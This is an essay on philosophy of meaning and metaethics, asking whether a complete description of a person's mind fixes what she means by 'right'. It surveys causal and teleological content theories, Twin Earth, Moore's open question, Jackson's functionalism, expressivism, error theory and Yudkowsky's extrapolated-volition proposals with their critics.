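Other theories try to avoid normative premises by starting from causes. In the simplest, a brain state represents whatever causes it. Horses cause Ana's horse-thoughts, so those thoughts are about horses. But a cow on a dark night may cause one too. The theory then implies that her thought is about horses or cows on dark nights, and that she hasn't made a mistake. Smith's dispositions to add raised the same difficulty. The philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to solve it by considering which causal link depends on the other. In his account, cows cause horse-thoughts only because horses do, but horses would cause them even if cows never did.

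Ruth Millikan and other defenders of teleological theories explain meaning by what a mechanism is for. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error, because natural selection favoured frogs whose snapping caught food. This partly answers Dai's complaint that the brain contains no design specification. Selection can provide something like one, but it is in the brain's evolutionary history, not its present wiring.

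Williams accepts a simple theory of this kind for perception and intention. In a thermostat, for example, a metal strip bends as the room warms, and each shape of the strip represents the temperature that is supposed to produce it. He doesn't think the simple theory extends to beliefs, because a belief can be false when everything is working properly. If Sally believes, on good evidence, that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, and it then falls down, her belief is false even though nothing in her brain has malfunctioned. Defenders of teleological theories hope that a more sophisticated version will cover such cases. Williams instead uses facts about justification for the beliefs and desires that come between perception and intention.

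A causal theory has particular trouble with "right". People taught Ana the word "horse" by showing her horses. When they taught her "right", she saw a child returning a toy, or her mother looking pleased. The regular cause of her judgments may therefore be her mother's approval, which would then be the meaning of "right" on a causal theory. Yet Ana can ask whether something her mother approved of was right. Fodor's repair would help if rightness caused her judgments and approval did so only because rightness did. Philosophers disagree about whether rightness can cause anything.

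Deriving meaning from function also has an odd result. Suppose moral judgment spread because it helped people cooperate with members of their own group. If this function determined what moral judgments mean, Ana would be asking whether stopping promotes cooperation within her group, and a judgment in favour of an outsider might count as a malfunction. But Ana could learn that her moral feelings originated this way and still wonder whether they were too narrow. A defender could reply that words acquire newer functions from how communities use them. The function of "right" would then depend on the history of Ana's community, as the outside-facts thesis implies.

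Davidson imagined an extreme case of dependence on history, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on a teleological theory its thoughts are not yet about anything, although its brain is the same as his.

### Twin Earth

Putnam gave the best-known argument that people with matching brains can mean different things. In 1975 he described Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. In 1750, before anybody knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same experiences and said all the same things about "water". Putnam concluded that the man on Earth was referring to H₂O and his double to XYZ. Human bodies contain water, so the two men could not match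 exactly, but the example works just as well with a substance that bodies don't contain.

A few years later Tyler Burge argued that meaning can also depend on other people. In his example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then supposed that the same man, with the same physical history, had lived in a community where people used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. The man would have expressed a different belief with the word, and that belief could have been true.

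If "right" works like "arthritis", the outside-facts thesis is true, and the researchers must add facts about Ana's community to their description. They would not need a human being to interpret those facts, just as the rivers of Twin Earth contain XYZ without anyone interpreting them. But many philosophers have concluded from a moral version of Twin Earth that the meaning of "right" does not depend on surroundings in this way.

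Even if it does, Ana's mind may fix part of what she is asking. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker regards Lewis's theory as the most developed internalist theory he knows of, meaning one that starts from what is inside the thinker. Lewis discussed Pierre, who has heard of London under the name "Londres" and believes it is pretty. If Pierre had instead heard of Bristol under that name, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, though nothing in his head would have been different. Lewis wanted to describe the belief that stays the same in both cases, which is roughly that the city Pierre has heard of as "Londres" is pretty.

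Ana's question might stay the same in that she is asking whether stopping has the feature that people around her talk about when they say "right". Her surroundings would then determine which feature that is. This resembles Nesov's suggestion that a mind can hold a pointer to something it doesn't contain.

Putnam himself came to doubt that further facts could settle what words refer to. He argued that somebody who explains that "water" refers to whatever causes people to use the word has only added a sentence to their theory, and "causes" needs interpreting as much as "water" did. "We interpret our languages, or nothing does," he wrote (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On a causal theory, however, the causes themselves connect the word to water, rather than the sentence about them, and they do so whether or not anybody has interpreted the word "causes". If "right" is connected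 in this way to some feature of actions, Ana can ask about that feature without an interpreter. Philosophers have plausible accounts of the connection for "water" and "horse", but they have not agreed on one for "right".

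## What is special about moral words

Philosophers may find "right" harder to explain than "water" or "awake" because it is more closely tied to decisions. Ana can learn that a liquid is water, or that a colleague is awake, without getting any closer to a decision, but if she concludes that stopping is right, she has more or less settled what to do. Some philosophers have argued from this difference that no non-moral description could capture what she means when she asks whether stopping is right. Others think "right" describes acts just as "water" describes liquids, and only has a more complicated definition.

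### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move without explanation from saying how things are to saying how they ought to be. Later philosophers turned this complaint into a rule about inference. Brandom (2006), in *Jackson—Week 6*, attributes to Hume's followers the view that descriptive premises support only descriptive conclusions, so an evaluative conclusion needs an evaluative premise. For example, the fact that Ana could stop the stranger's bleeding does not imply that she ought to, unless we add that people ought to help when they can.

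Hume's rule, like Sawin's claim about preference orders, concerns the answer to Ana's question, not what she means by "right". So it does not directly prevent the researchers from deriving what her question means from a description of her mind.

But it does cause trouble indirectly. Suppose they derive, from descriptive premises alone, that Ana's sentence "It is right to stop" is true exactly when stopping produces the most well-being. They then establish that stopping does produce the most well-being, so her sentence is true. Since they speak English too, they can conclude that it is right to stop, deriving an "ought" from an "is". Anyone who accepts Hume's rule has to find a fault in this reasoning. One option is to deny that anyone could derive such a truth condition. Brandom considers another, that calling a moral belief true does not describe it. He thinks this is hard to defend, because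 "true" seems to mean the same thing whatever we apply it to.

Hume's rule may also be false. We call a man cruel on descriptive grounds, such as that he hurts animals for amusement, and conclude that he is behaving badly, so the word "cruel" seems to take us from a description to an evaluation. Michael Dummett's example of "Boche", a French term of abuse from the First World War, shows that having a word for such an inference doesn't make the inference good. People who used the word applied it to anyone German and inferred that the person was barbarous. Brandom replies that this inference is bad because plenty of Germans are not barbarous, not because every step from description to evaluation is bad. That seems right, but the researchers would still need to know which steps are good, and they could not learn this just from a description of the people who take them.

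### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore offered a test for proposed definitions of "good". Applied to "right", his argument goes like this:

1. If "right" meant the same as some non-moral expression, such as "produces the most well-being", nobody who understood both could seriously ask whether an act that produces the most well-being is right.
2. People can seriously ask this, whichever non-moral expression we choose.
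3. So "right" does not mean the same as any non-moral expression.
4. So rightness is not a non-moral property.

Someone can ask whether it is right to maximise well-being and still seem to understand every word of the question, whereas someone who asks whether a vegan eats meat has not understood the word "vegan". This is the openness that torekp noticed with the word "awake".

Critics have attacked every step of Moore's argument. A correct definition need not be obvious, even for a familiar word, so the first premise may be false. William Frankena objected that the second premise assumes what Moore had to prove, since a person who thinks that "right" means "produces the most well-being" will say the question only looks open. The best-known reply, which concerns the last step, is that two concepts can refer to the same property. People could once have wondered whether water was H₂O, even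 though it was H₂O all along.

Like torekp's reply about wakefulness, this leaves open the possibility that a description fixes what Ana is asking. In the case of water, though, people stopped asking whether H₂O was water once they learned that the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes was H₂O, because they already knew what sort of discovery would answer the question. It is much less clear what sort of discovery would persuade people to stop asking whether maximising well-being is right.

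Moore thought that goodness was a property no natural science could describe. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, illustrates such views with a creation story. God makes a world with all its natural properties and then rests, but nothing in it is good or bad until God adds moral properties and laws that connect them to the natural ones. If so, a description in non-moral terms cannot name what Ana is asking about. The researchers could report her question only by using a moral word themselves and saying that she wants to know whether stopping is right. That translation could be correct or mistaken, so they would still be discovering what she means. It is harder to explain what connects her word to such a property. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, doubt that anyone who holds this view can explain why two English speakers pick out the same property with "morally good", let alone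 why Croatian speakers pick it out with "moralno dobro".

### Rightness as a role

Frank Jackson, one of the two, had already argued for the opposite view in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). He started from the supervenience of the moral on the non-moral. In principle, we could write a complete non-moral description of every possible world in which "Somebody acted rightly" is true, and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting sentence would be enormous, but it would contain no moral words. It would be true wherever the original is true, because it covers all those worlds. The original would also be true wherever the long sentence is, because supervenience rules out two worlds that match in every non-moral respect but differ morally. By the same method, we could construct a non-moral predicate that applies to all possible right acts and to nothing else. Jackson concluded that rightness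 is a descriptive property.

In *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, Williamson (2001) objects that this conclusion follows only from stronger and more doubtful versions of supervenience than the one Jackson cites. Another objection is that two predicates can apply to exactly the same things and still seem to pick out different properties, as "has three sides" and "has three angles" do.

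Even if the argument succeeds, it is little use to the researchers, because they could not compile the list without already knowing which acts are right. Yablo points out in *Red, Bitter, Best* that there may be many decent candidates for an evaluative property, and that supervenience shows at most that they must all be descriptive.

Jackson therefore used folk morality, the body of moral opinion that ordinary people share, to connect the word with one particular property. Jackson and Pettit divide folk morality into three kinds of clause. Input clauses specify which acts, described in non-moral terms, are right or wrong. Internal role clauses relate moral terms to one another. Output clauses relate moral beliefs to action. For example, people who come to believe they ought not to eat meat tend to become vegetarians. On this account, "right" means whatever property fills the role these clauses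 give the word.

Imagine a village with only two moral words, whose whole moral theory is this:

- **Input:** Keeping an ordinary promise is right. Hurting someone for fun is wrong.
- **Internal role:** Every act is either right or wrong, and none is both.
- **Output:** People who believe that an act is right are usually inclined to do it.

Replacing "right" with X and "wrong" with Y turns the theory into the claim that there are two properties, X and Y, such that keeping an ordinary promise has X, hurting someone for fun has Y, every act has exactly one of them, and people who believe that an act has X are usually inclined to do it. To be right is to have X. This definition contains no moral words, because it defines "right" and "wrong" together by their places in the theory.

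Suppose the villagers are inclined to do whatever they believe will produce the most well-being, and also whatever they believe follows rules that everyone could accept. Each of these properties is a candidate for X, with its absence as Y:

| Act | Produces the most well-being | Follows rules that everyone could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an ordinary promise | Yes | Yes |
| Hurting someone for fun | No | No |
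| Breaking a promise to help a stranger | Yes | No |

Both candidates satisfy all the clauses but give opposite answers to Ana's question. The villagers could exclude one by adding a clause that it is right to break a promise to help a stranger. But then anyone who denied this would be rejecting part of what gives "right" its meaning. If the villagers also insisted that breaking a promise is always wrong, no property would fit. Then either nothing is right, or "right" refers to whatever property comes closest to fitting. Williamson saw the general difficulty that a theory weak enough to guarantee that something satisfies it may be so weak that several things do.

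The definition also contains the word "believe". Researchers who had only a description of neurons would have to work out what the villagers believe about their acts before they could use the output clause. So defining "right" by its role relies on a theory of how thoughts get their content, rather than replacing one.

Real folk morality has far more clauses than the village's, and some of them conflict. Jackson's definition therefore uses mature folk morality, which is what people would reach after enough debate and critical reflection. Jackson and Pettit are hopeful that people would agree in the end, and note that philosophers who publish arguments about ethics seem to share this hope. But they accept that there may be several mature theories. People would then mean slightly different things by "right", and some of their disagreements would be merely verbal.

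Yablo doubts that this definition can do without evaluative terms. Future debate might go badly, with people relying on slanted analogies or giving in to self-interest, and nobody today thinks that the result would settle what is right. The definition therefore has to refer to where people would end up if they developed their views reasonably, and "reasonably" is an evaluative term. Defining "reasonable" in the same way would be circular, because it would pick out whatever fills its role in the theory we would reach by developing our views about reason in the most reasonable way.

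Jackson also answers Moore, saying that the question whether some property is rightness is open now because folk morality is still under negotiation. Anyone who finds it open after the negotiation is over, he says, still has a mistaken picture of meaning. Yablo finds this dogmatic. He thinks part of what we mean by "right" is that a dissident could show that everyone has been wrong about it, and that we should not have to dismiss that person as misusing the word.

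If Jackson is right, nobody has to supply a standard for Ana's question. Her grasp of the clauses is in her mind, and the rest depends on how other people use the word and how their debates would go, as the outside-facts thesis implies. Jackson also thinks the definition is true because of what "right" means, so someone who understood the word and had a long enough description could derive what she is asking. This is the most direct challenge to the missing-premise thesis. But if Yablo is right that the definition needs the word "reasonable", the derivation still requires a normative premise.

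### Moral Twin Earth

Jackson's main rivals among those who think moral properties are natural hold that "right" refers to things in the way Putnam thought "water" did. On this theory, which Richard Boyd developed, a moral word refers to the natural property that regulates people's use of it. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, devised a thought experiment to refute the theory.

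Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth. Its inhabitants have words that sound like "right" and "wrong", argue about which acts they apply to, and usually do what they call "right". But different properties regulate their use of these words. Suppose our use of "right" tracks what produces the most happiness, while theirs tracks what conforms to certain duties. If Boyd's theory is correct, the two words refer to different properties. A traveller who heard the twins say that breaking a promise to help a stranger is not "right" should then conclude that they were talking about something else, as a traveller to Putnam's Twin Earth would on finding that the "water" there is XYZ. But Horgan and Timmons think it far more natural to say that the twins disagree with us about what is right.

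In a later paper they used the same case against Jackson. If the two planets have different folk moralities, his definition also gives their words different meanings. Elliott and Isserow reply on Jackson's behalf in *Moral Kombat* that people can disagree without meaning the same things by their words, because disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes. They add that if the twins called acts "right" only when the acts involved vigorous exercise, and "permissible" when they involved going to the gym, we would be inclined to think the twins were talking about fitness. So our sense that the twins in the original case disagree with us seems to come from how they use the word.

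Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that this sense of disagreement is no evidence about meaning. Putnam asked English speakers to apply their own word, "water", to an unfamiliar liquid, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask them whether a word in an invented language means the same as one of theirs. Knowing how to use a word does not equip anyone to answer that. The average child learns about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, many of them from a single encounter. A blind child may know water only by its taste and feel, from bathtubs and sippy cups, and still be able to talk about it with everyone else. Children learn moral words early too, and it would be surprising if this gave them a field linguist's skills. Dowell compares semantics to biology, where a lay person's opinion on whether two processes are of the same type does not count as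 data.

Her argument removes a reason to reject Boyd's theory but doesn't give much reason to accept it. It also doesn't affect the more ordinary evidence from translation. Bilingual people translate moral words between communities with quite different moral opinions, and they don't usually conclude that one community has no word for "wrong". Linguists can study how well these translations work without using thought experiments about imaginary planets.

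Williams accepts the intuition and tries to explain it. He imagines two communities: Utilitas, where people blame anyone who could have produced more pleasure, and Kantopia, where people blame anyone who acts on a principle they could not will everybody to follow. When a Kantopian says that it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save many, and a visitor from Utilitas denies it, they appear to contradict each other. On the theory he applied to Sally, they do, because both use the concept of wrongness to decide whom to blame. At least one community is therefore badly mistaken about what is wrong.

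Other philosophers explain the same intuition by calling wrongness a reference magnet, a property so fundamental that words refer to it even when another property fits people's usage better. Williams replies that a community of egoists might use "wrong" for acts that fail to serve the agent's interests. Self-interest may be just as fundamental, in economics or psychology, so their word would refer to acts against self-interest instead. Williams holds that wrongness attracts only concepts with the right role, such as guiding blame.

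The hardest case for Williams is a person with depraved moral views, such as Sarpek, who lives by a code of honour and blames Theresa for being kind. If Sarpek's upbringing gave him good grounds for his opinions, Williams would still interpret him as falsely believing that kindness is wrong. If his opinions are as unreasonable as his blame, he may be more like Suzy, whose concept had no determinate meaning.

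If Horgan and Timmons's intuition is sound, it counts against the outside-facts thesis, at least in Boyd's version, because two people with different surroundings could be asking the same moral question. The researchers would have to test the water to find out what "water" refers to, but they might be able to tell from Ana's mind alone that she is asking a moral question, by seeing how her verdicts affect what she does and whom she blames. Those effects do not tell them which acts are right, however. To identify the property that "right" refers to, they would need Williams's premises about reasons or something equally contentious.

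*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes someone who knows everything about what is right and everything about what is "right" in the twins' sense, but must still choose which to consult. Knowing all about both properties does not settle that choice. If Ana's question is really about what to do, she may not be asking about either property.

### Deciding instead of describing

Expressivists take this view because they think moral judgments express attitudes or plans. The expressivist Simon Blackburn says ethics requires only "a natural world, and patterns of reaction to it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*).

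Allan Gibbard worked out the most detailed version. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he proposed that the question of what one ought to do is simply the question of what to do. When Ana concludes that she ought to stop, she has decided to stop. People can also plan for situations they will never face, such as being Julius Caesar at the Rubicon. When the researchers say that Ana ought to stop, they are planning what to do if they were in her position. Gibbard had earlier suggested that an act is morally wrong if it makes sense for the person to feel guilty about it and for others to be angry. Asking whether an act is wrong is then partly asking how to feel about it.

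On this account, the visitor from Utilitas and the Kantopian disagree, even if different properties regulate their use of moral words, because nobody could carry out both of their plans.

An obvious difficulty, which the philosopher Peter Geach raised against earlier theories of this sort, is that people use moral words without settling anything. Ana can think, "If the stranger is hurt, I ought to stop", before she has decided to stop. Gibbard's solution is to treat a judgment as ruling out combinations of facts and plans. Suppose the stranger is either hurt or pretending. A complete plan says what to do in each case, so there are four:

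| Plan | If the stranger is hurt | If the stranger is pretending |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | Stop | Stop |
| Never stop | Walk on | Walk on |
| Stop only for the hurt | Stop | Walk on |
| Stop only for pretenders | Walk on | Stop |

Two possible facts and four plans make eight combinations. Ana's conditional thought rules out the two in which the stranger is hurt and the plan is to walk on. If she then learns that the stranger is hurt, she can rule out the four in which the stranger is pretending. In both remaining combinations, the plan is to stop, so she can conclude that she ought to stop. Critics ask why planning to stop and planning to walk on should conflict in the same way as two contradictory beliefs. Gibbard took it as basic that they do.

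The table also illustrates Hume's rule. The researchers could learn from a complete description of the facts that the stranger is hurt, but all four plans would remain, two for stopping and two for walking on. No further facts would rule out any of them.

Yet the description could show that Ana is choosing between these plans, and so it could fix what she is asking. Recording her indecision is not the same as being undecided, but this is true of any question. Someone can also record that Ana wonders whether it is raining without wondering about it themselves. The two questions differ because a record with enough facts would settle whether it is raining, but somebody would still have to decide what to do.

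Ana is already deciding, so no interpreter is needed to do it. If running the program produces a mind like hers, that mind decides too. The researchers need to decide for themselves only if they want to say whether her answer is correct, because on Gibbard's view, to call it correct is to agree with it. If expressivism is true, the argument for an interpreter was right that the facts do not supply the standard, but wrong that an interpreter must, because the person who asks the question supplies it.

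Expressivists can agree with Jackson that moral properties are natural. Majors (2005) notes in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties* that Gibbard, an expressivist, also argues for this from supervenience. A complete plan must treat situations alike if they are alike in every factual respect, so all the acts a given plan recommends share some natural property. Anyone who plans is therefore committed to the view that some natural property is what makes an act the thing to do. But Gibbard thinks that identifying this property requires a view about how to live, which a description of mature folk morality would not settle.

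### If nothing is right

J. L. Mackie agreed with Moore that moral words are meant to describe something beyond the natural facts, but thought that no such thing exists. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that moral judgments presuppose requirements that bind people whatever they want, and that such requirements would be unlike anything else we know of. According to Horgan and Timmons, he also found it strange that these requirements should depend on the non-moral facts, as supervenience says they do. He concluded that ordinary moral judgments are false, a position called error theory.

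Error theory requires Ana's question to have a definite content. When a villager asks which witch soured the milk, we can say his question rests on a mistake only because we know what he means by "witch". A description of Ana's mind might show that by "right" she means something that binds everybody. Whether anything does depends on what the world is like, which her mind cannot settle. If nothing does, neither stopping nor walking on is right in her sense. An interpreter who gave "right" a more modest meaning, so that one of them counted as right, would be changing the question.

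Jackson and Pettit explain that someone could reach this position from theirs by insisting on a very strong output clause, such as that anyone who believes an act is right must want it done, and then arguing that no property fits. They prefer to relax the clause. Scientists once thought atoms were indivisible, but when physicists split one, people kept using the word "atom" instead of concluding that there were no atoms. Jackson and Pettit point out that Mackie himself discussed ethical topics throughout the second part of his book, which makes sense if he thought some properties come close enough to filling the moral roles.

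So the researchers would have to find out whether Ana's "right" is more like "atom" or "witch". They could tell her that no obligation applies to people regardless of what they want, and see whether she gives up her question about the stranger or keeps asking it.

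## Letting a person's idealised reflection define the question

If Ana's reaction to news about obligation can show part of what she means by "right", perhaps her other reactions can show the rest. The researchers could work out what she would judge if she knew all the relevant facts, had heard every argument and could think for as long as she liked. They could then say that stopping is right, in her sense, exactly when she would judge it right under those conditions, and that her tired answers are mistakes if she would take them back under the same conditions. The standard of correctness would come from her own mind, so the description would already contain it.

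### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers developed versions of this idea long before anyone suggested applying it to a program. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. On this view, everyone who asks a moral question is asking about the same observer. A description of Ana's mind would therefore show that she is using this concept, but the observer's reactions, not hers, would make an answer correct.

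In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He defined moral wrongness by the moral code that fully rational people would support for a society they expected to live in. Brandt meant these definitions to improve on ordinary language rather than report what people already mean, so even if they are useful, they could miss what Ana is trying to ask.

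In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tried to capture what people already mean when they talk about reasons. He argued that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of them would want them to do in their actual circumstances. This may differ from what the rational version would do. In a case Smith discussed, a squash player has lost badly and is so angry that he would hit the winner if he went over to shake hands. A calm version of him would shake hands, but would advise the angry one to leave the court. Smith thought our talk of reasons assumes that all fully rational people would give the same advice about the same circumstances. He accepted that if they would not, there are no reasons of the kind we talk about.

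### A computation that nobody can write down

Yudkowsky's version also starts from the person's mind, but on his account "right" does not mean "what my mind would approve of". To explain how this is possible, *The Meaning of Right* describes imaginary people who can't count, but whose brains automatically register the remainder when a group of objects is divided into fives. A group of 17 stones looks to them like a group of 2. They might have a word for this look without being able to define it, but anyone who said that 17 stones had the same look as 3 would still be wrong. Their brains compute the property, but 17 stones would leave a remainder of 2 whatever happened to their brains.

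Yudkowsky thinks "right" names a property of this sort, computed by a much larger procedure. The procedure takes into account whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice was done, and many other things. It also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind about these matters. People use the procedure every day but can't write it down, any more than they can list their own neurons.

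Yudkowsky argues that because "right" names a fixed computation, a pill that made him want to kill people would not make killing right. It would only mean that something other than morality controlled his actions. He answers Moore's open question similarly. When people ask whether the things this computation favours are really right, they unknowingly use the same computation to consider the question. If they could write out both sides in full, they would see that they were asking whether A is A. This is the same reply as the one about water and H₂O, but he adds that the question still feels open because nobody has ever seen the moral formula.

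The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a shorter summary, that "I should do this" means "I would try to do this if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, rejected it by describing two calculators on which someone enters 2 + 3. The first is built to calculate the sum, and it can get this wrong. The second is built to calculate what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct, even 7. Yudkowsky thinks people resemble the first calculator because they ask what will keep their friends from getting hurt, not what they will decide.

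Ord replied that he still didn't see where the particular question came from. If Ana's question depends on what she would want after hearing the best arguments, it seems we must also specify a date. Suppose her values change when she is fifty. Either she meant something different by "right" before then, or she was mistaken at one of the two times, and Ord wanted to know which.

The philosopher Richard Chappell read the proposal as saying that "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things like survival and happiness. The word has this meaning because the speaker, after some suitable idealisation, wants X, Y and Z. Ana's mind would then determine what her word refers to, but the word would not refer to her mind, just as "water" does not refer to the people who use it. If this account is correct, a complete description of Ana fixes what she is asking, even if she can't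 state it.

### Extrapolating what people want

Someone would still have to find the computation. Yudkowsky imagined a calculator that can't inspect its own transistors and wants another machine to examine them, discover which question they embody, and answer it. He had already proposed a similar procedure for people in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which said that an extremely powerful AI should have the goal of doing what humanity would want under better conditions.

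His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people. An observer who could look inside Fred's mind might find that he hates Steve and made up the explanation afterwards. The observer might also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The researchers could study Ana's answers in the same way.

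When applied to humanity as a whole, the procedure extrapolates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky expected three problems: "spread", when someone's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable; "muddle", when they conflict; and "distance", when the person today would struggle to understand them. For example, Fred's wishes are muddled if he would not want a banana once he got it, but would complain if he didn't get one.

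*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later summary, limits the result to what most existing humans would want in common, so it could exclude a conclusion that only Ana would reach. The procedure would reveal what she means by "right" only if most other people are asking the same question she is, which Yudkowsky thought likely because human brains are so similar.

### Finding an answer without defining it

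Sawin objected that a reliable way to find out whether a claim is true need not be what the claim means. Suppose Bob is so careful that, given enough time, he calls a liquid water if and only if it is water. His considered verdict is always right, but it doesn't define the word "water". If "water" meant "whatever Bob would call water after reflection", Bob would have to start by asking what he would call water after reflection. To answer that, he would have to ask the same question again, and so on, so he would never test the liquid.

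This is a good objection to Ord's summary. Yudkowsky can reply that Ana asks whether the stranger is hurt and what her friend will lose, not what she herself would judge, just as Bob tests the liquid. But his computation also includes whatever arguments would sway her, and that part does seem to depend on what she would judge. The objection still has force for questions on which she has no settled criteria, only a disposition to find some arguments convincing.

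Dai made a similar point using pi. A machine could find a digit of pi by working out what people would say if they calculated carefully for long enough. This might be an excellent method, but the people's answer doesn't define the digit, since they could all make the same mistake.

Idealised reflection may be the best standard we have for what is right, but the lack of a better test doesn't turn a test into a definition. This holds even if "right" has no agreed definition, unlike pi, which is independently defined as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. For centuries people tested gold by rubbing it on a dark stone and looking at the streak, but leaving the right streak was never what made something gold.

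We trust Bob's verdicts because we know independently what water is, but the researchers have no such independent knowledge to check the verdicts of Ana's idealised self against. Neither example shows that extrapolating people is a bad way to answer moral questions.

### What the idealised self is asking

Dai (2011), in *Another Argument Against Eliezer's Meta-Ethics*, raised a different problem. If "right" in Ana's mouth refers to the conclusions of an idealised Ana, we can ask whether the idealised Ana also uses the word. Dai saw three possible answers and thought that none was satisfactory:

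- She doesn't use it. This is hard to believe of someone who is thinking about morality.
- She uses it with the same meaning as Ana. Then stopping is right if she concludes that it is right, so she has nothing to go on except her own conclusion, which she has not reached yet.
- She uses it with a different meaning. Then Ana should suspect that her theory of what she means is wrong, since a wiser version of her doesn't mean that.

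The commenter jimrandomh accepted that a person and their idealised self mean the same thing by "right", but denied that this makes the definition circular. He treated the idealised self as a function that takes a statement and returns a score for how good it is. To score one act, the function may need to determine whether another act is right, so it runs itself on that question. This is called recursion, and it is harmless if every chain of questions eventually ends.

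Mathematicians define the factorial of a number using the factorial of the number below it. The factorial of 3 is 3 times the factorial of 2, and so on down to the factorial of 0, which is defined as 1, so the chain stops and the answer is 6. A definition that said only that the factorial of 3 is the factorial of 3 would be true but useless. The idealised Ana's questions may also reach an end, if she asks whether it is right to leave the stranger, then whether his need is serious, and finally whether he is bleeding, which she can settle by looking.

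Dai thought this was perhaps the most promising reply but was not sure it worked. His doubt came from arguments over moral theory. Some utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, so they favour adding another moderately happy person to the world. Others want to maximise average well-being, so they may oppose it. When the idealised self considers which theory is right, what does "right" mean to it? The question of which theory is right may not reduce to a simpler one, such as whether somebody is bleeding.

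Another commenter defended the answer Dai had found hard to believe, using the example of the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures in one of Yudkowsky's stories who care about making heaps of the correct size. The correct sizes are prime numbers. The Pebblesorters argue about correctness in mysterious terms, but the computation behind their preferences only has to count pebbles. An idealised Ana might likewise settle moral questions without using moral words.

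These replies show that the circle can be avoided, but not that Ana's own reasoning avoids it. The researchers could investigate this by running her program to see whether her reflection on a question ends. If it never ends, the proposal would provide no standard for that question.

### Disagreement and infallibility

Chappell rejected the view he had helped to clarify. He imagined two people who disagree about abortion and would not change their minds whatever else they learned. If each uses "right" to mean whatever their own idealised values favour, both may be saying something true. They would want different things without contradicting each other. Chappell thought this was a mistake about morality, because people who argue about abortion are trying to be right about something that doesn't depend on either of them.

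Yudkowsky's defenders replied that such cases may be rarer than they look. Human beings have similar brains and respond to similar arguments, so two people who seem to have different values may share the same values but have made different errors. One commenter said that standards shared by all sane human beings would be good enough, even if some aliens could never accept them. Chappell answered that even a creature with radically different desires could share our concept of what there is reason to do, and be wrong about it.

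As with Moral Twin Earth, our sense of whether aliens share a concept is weak evidence. The disagreement about abortion is stronger evidence, because both people speak English and learned "wrong" in much the same way. If other speakers help to fix what a word means, as in Burge's arthritis example, the two people could mean the same thing by "wrong" however much their idealised selves disagreed. Chappell's objection therefore counts against letting each person's reflection fix the meaning separately, but it counts less against an account in which the whole community helps to fix it.

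Chappell's other objection is that the account makes people strangely infallible. Ana could know, without investigating anything, that her most fundamental values are right, since they determine what "right" means. She may not know what those values are, and Dai added that she may not have worked out what they imply. But Chappell thought these errors were like choosing a bad means to an end. On this account, she could never be wrong about the ends themselves, yet people do wonder whether their deepest values are mistaken.

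*The Meaning of Right* contains a partial answer. Yudkowsky once thought he knew nothing about morality and might have to discover it from scratch. He later asked how, if so, he had known that morality was not just "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". He was already relying on some moral knowledge when he rejected that rule. So when Ana doubts one of her values, she may be relying on her others. This accounts for doubts about each value in turn but not for a doubt about all of them together, and Dai said that he could and did question whether an extrapolation of his values would be on the right track.

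### Which idealisation to apply

All these replies assume that there is a fact about what Ana would conclude after idealised reflection. Yudkowsky himself noted that people have no display on the back of the neck that shows their volition. Even with a complete readout of Fred's brain, someone has to define the procedure for working out what Fred wants from it. A procedure can be called an extrapolation without being one, as in Yudkowsky's joke example of replacing Fred with a potted plant and decoding the waving of its leaves.

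We can dismiss the potted plant, but choosing among sensible procedures is harder. We might prefer the procedure whose results agree however a person reflects, but Nesov pointed out that coherence is only a heuristic. He thought we want to improve a mind in the right way, not in a coherent way, and saw nothing wrong with incoherent growth unless it was a sign of some particular error. Nesov could accept this standard because he thought any explicit definition of morality was open to improvement. But if idealised reflection is supposed to define "right", we can't choose the procedure by asking which one improves people in the right way.

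Dai asked Nesov whose method he would use to extrapolate Dai if the two of them favoured different ones. For example, Nesov might trust long reflection, while Dai might think it dangerous and want his extrapolated self to start experimenting with changes to its own mind after a moderate amount of theorising. Nesov said that he would think about the problem more, or look for a reliable process for doing so. That is sensible, but thinking for longer is the method Dai distrusts in this example.

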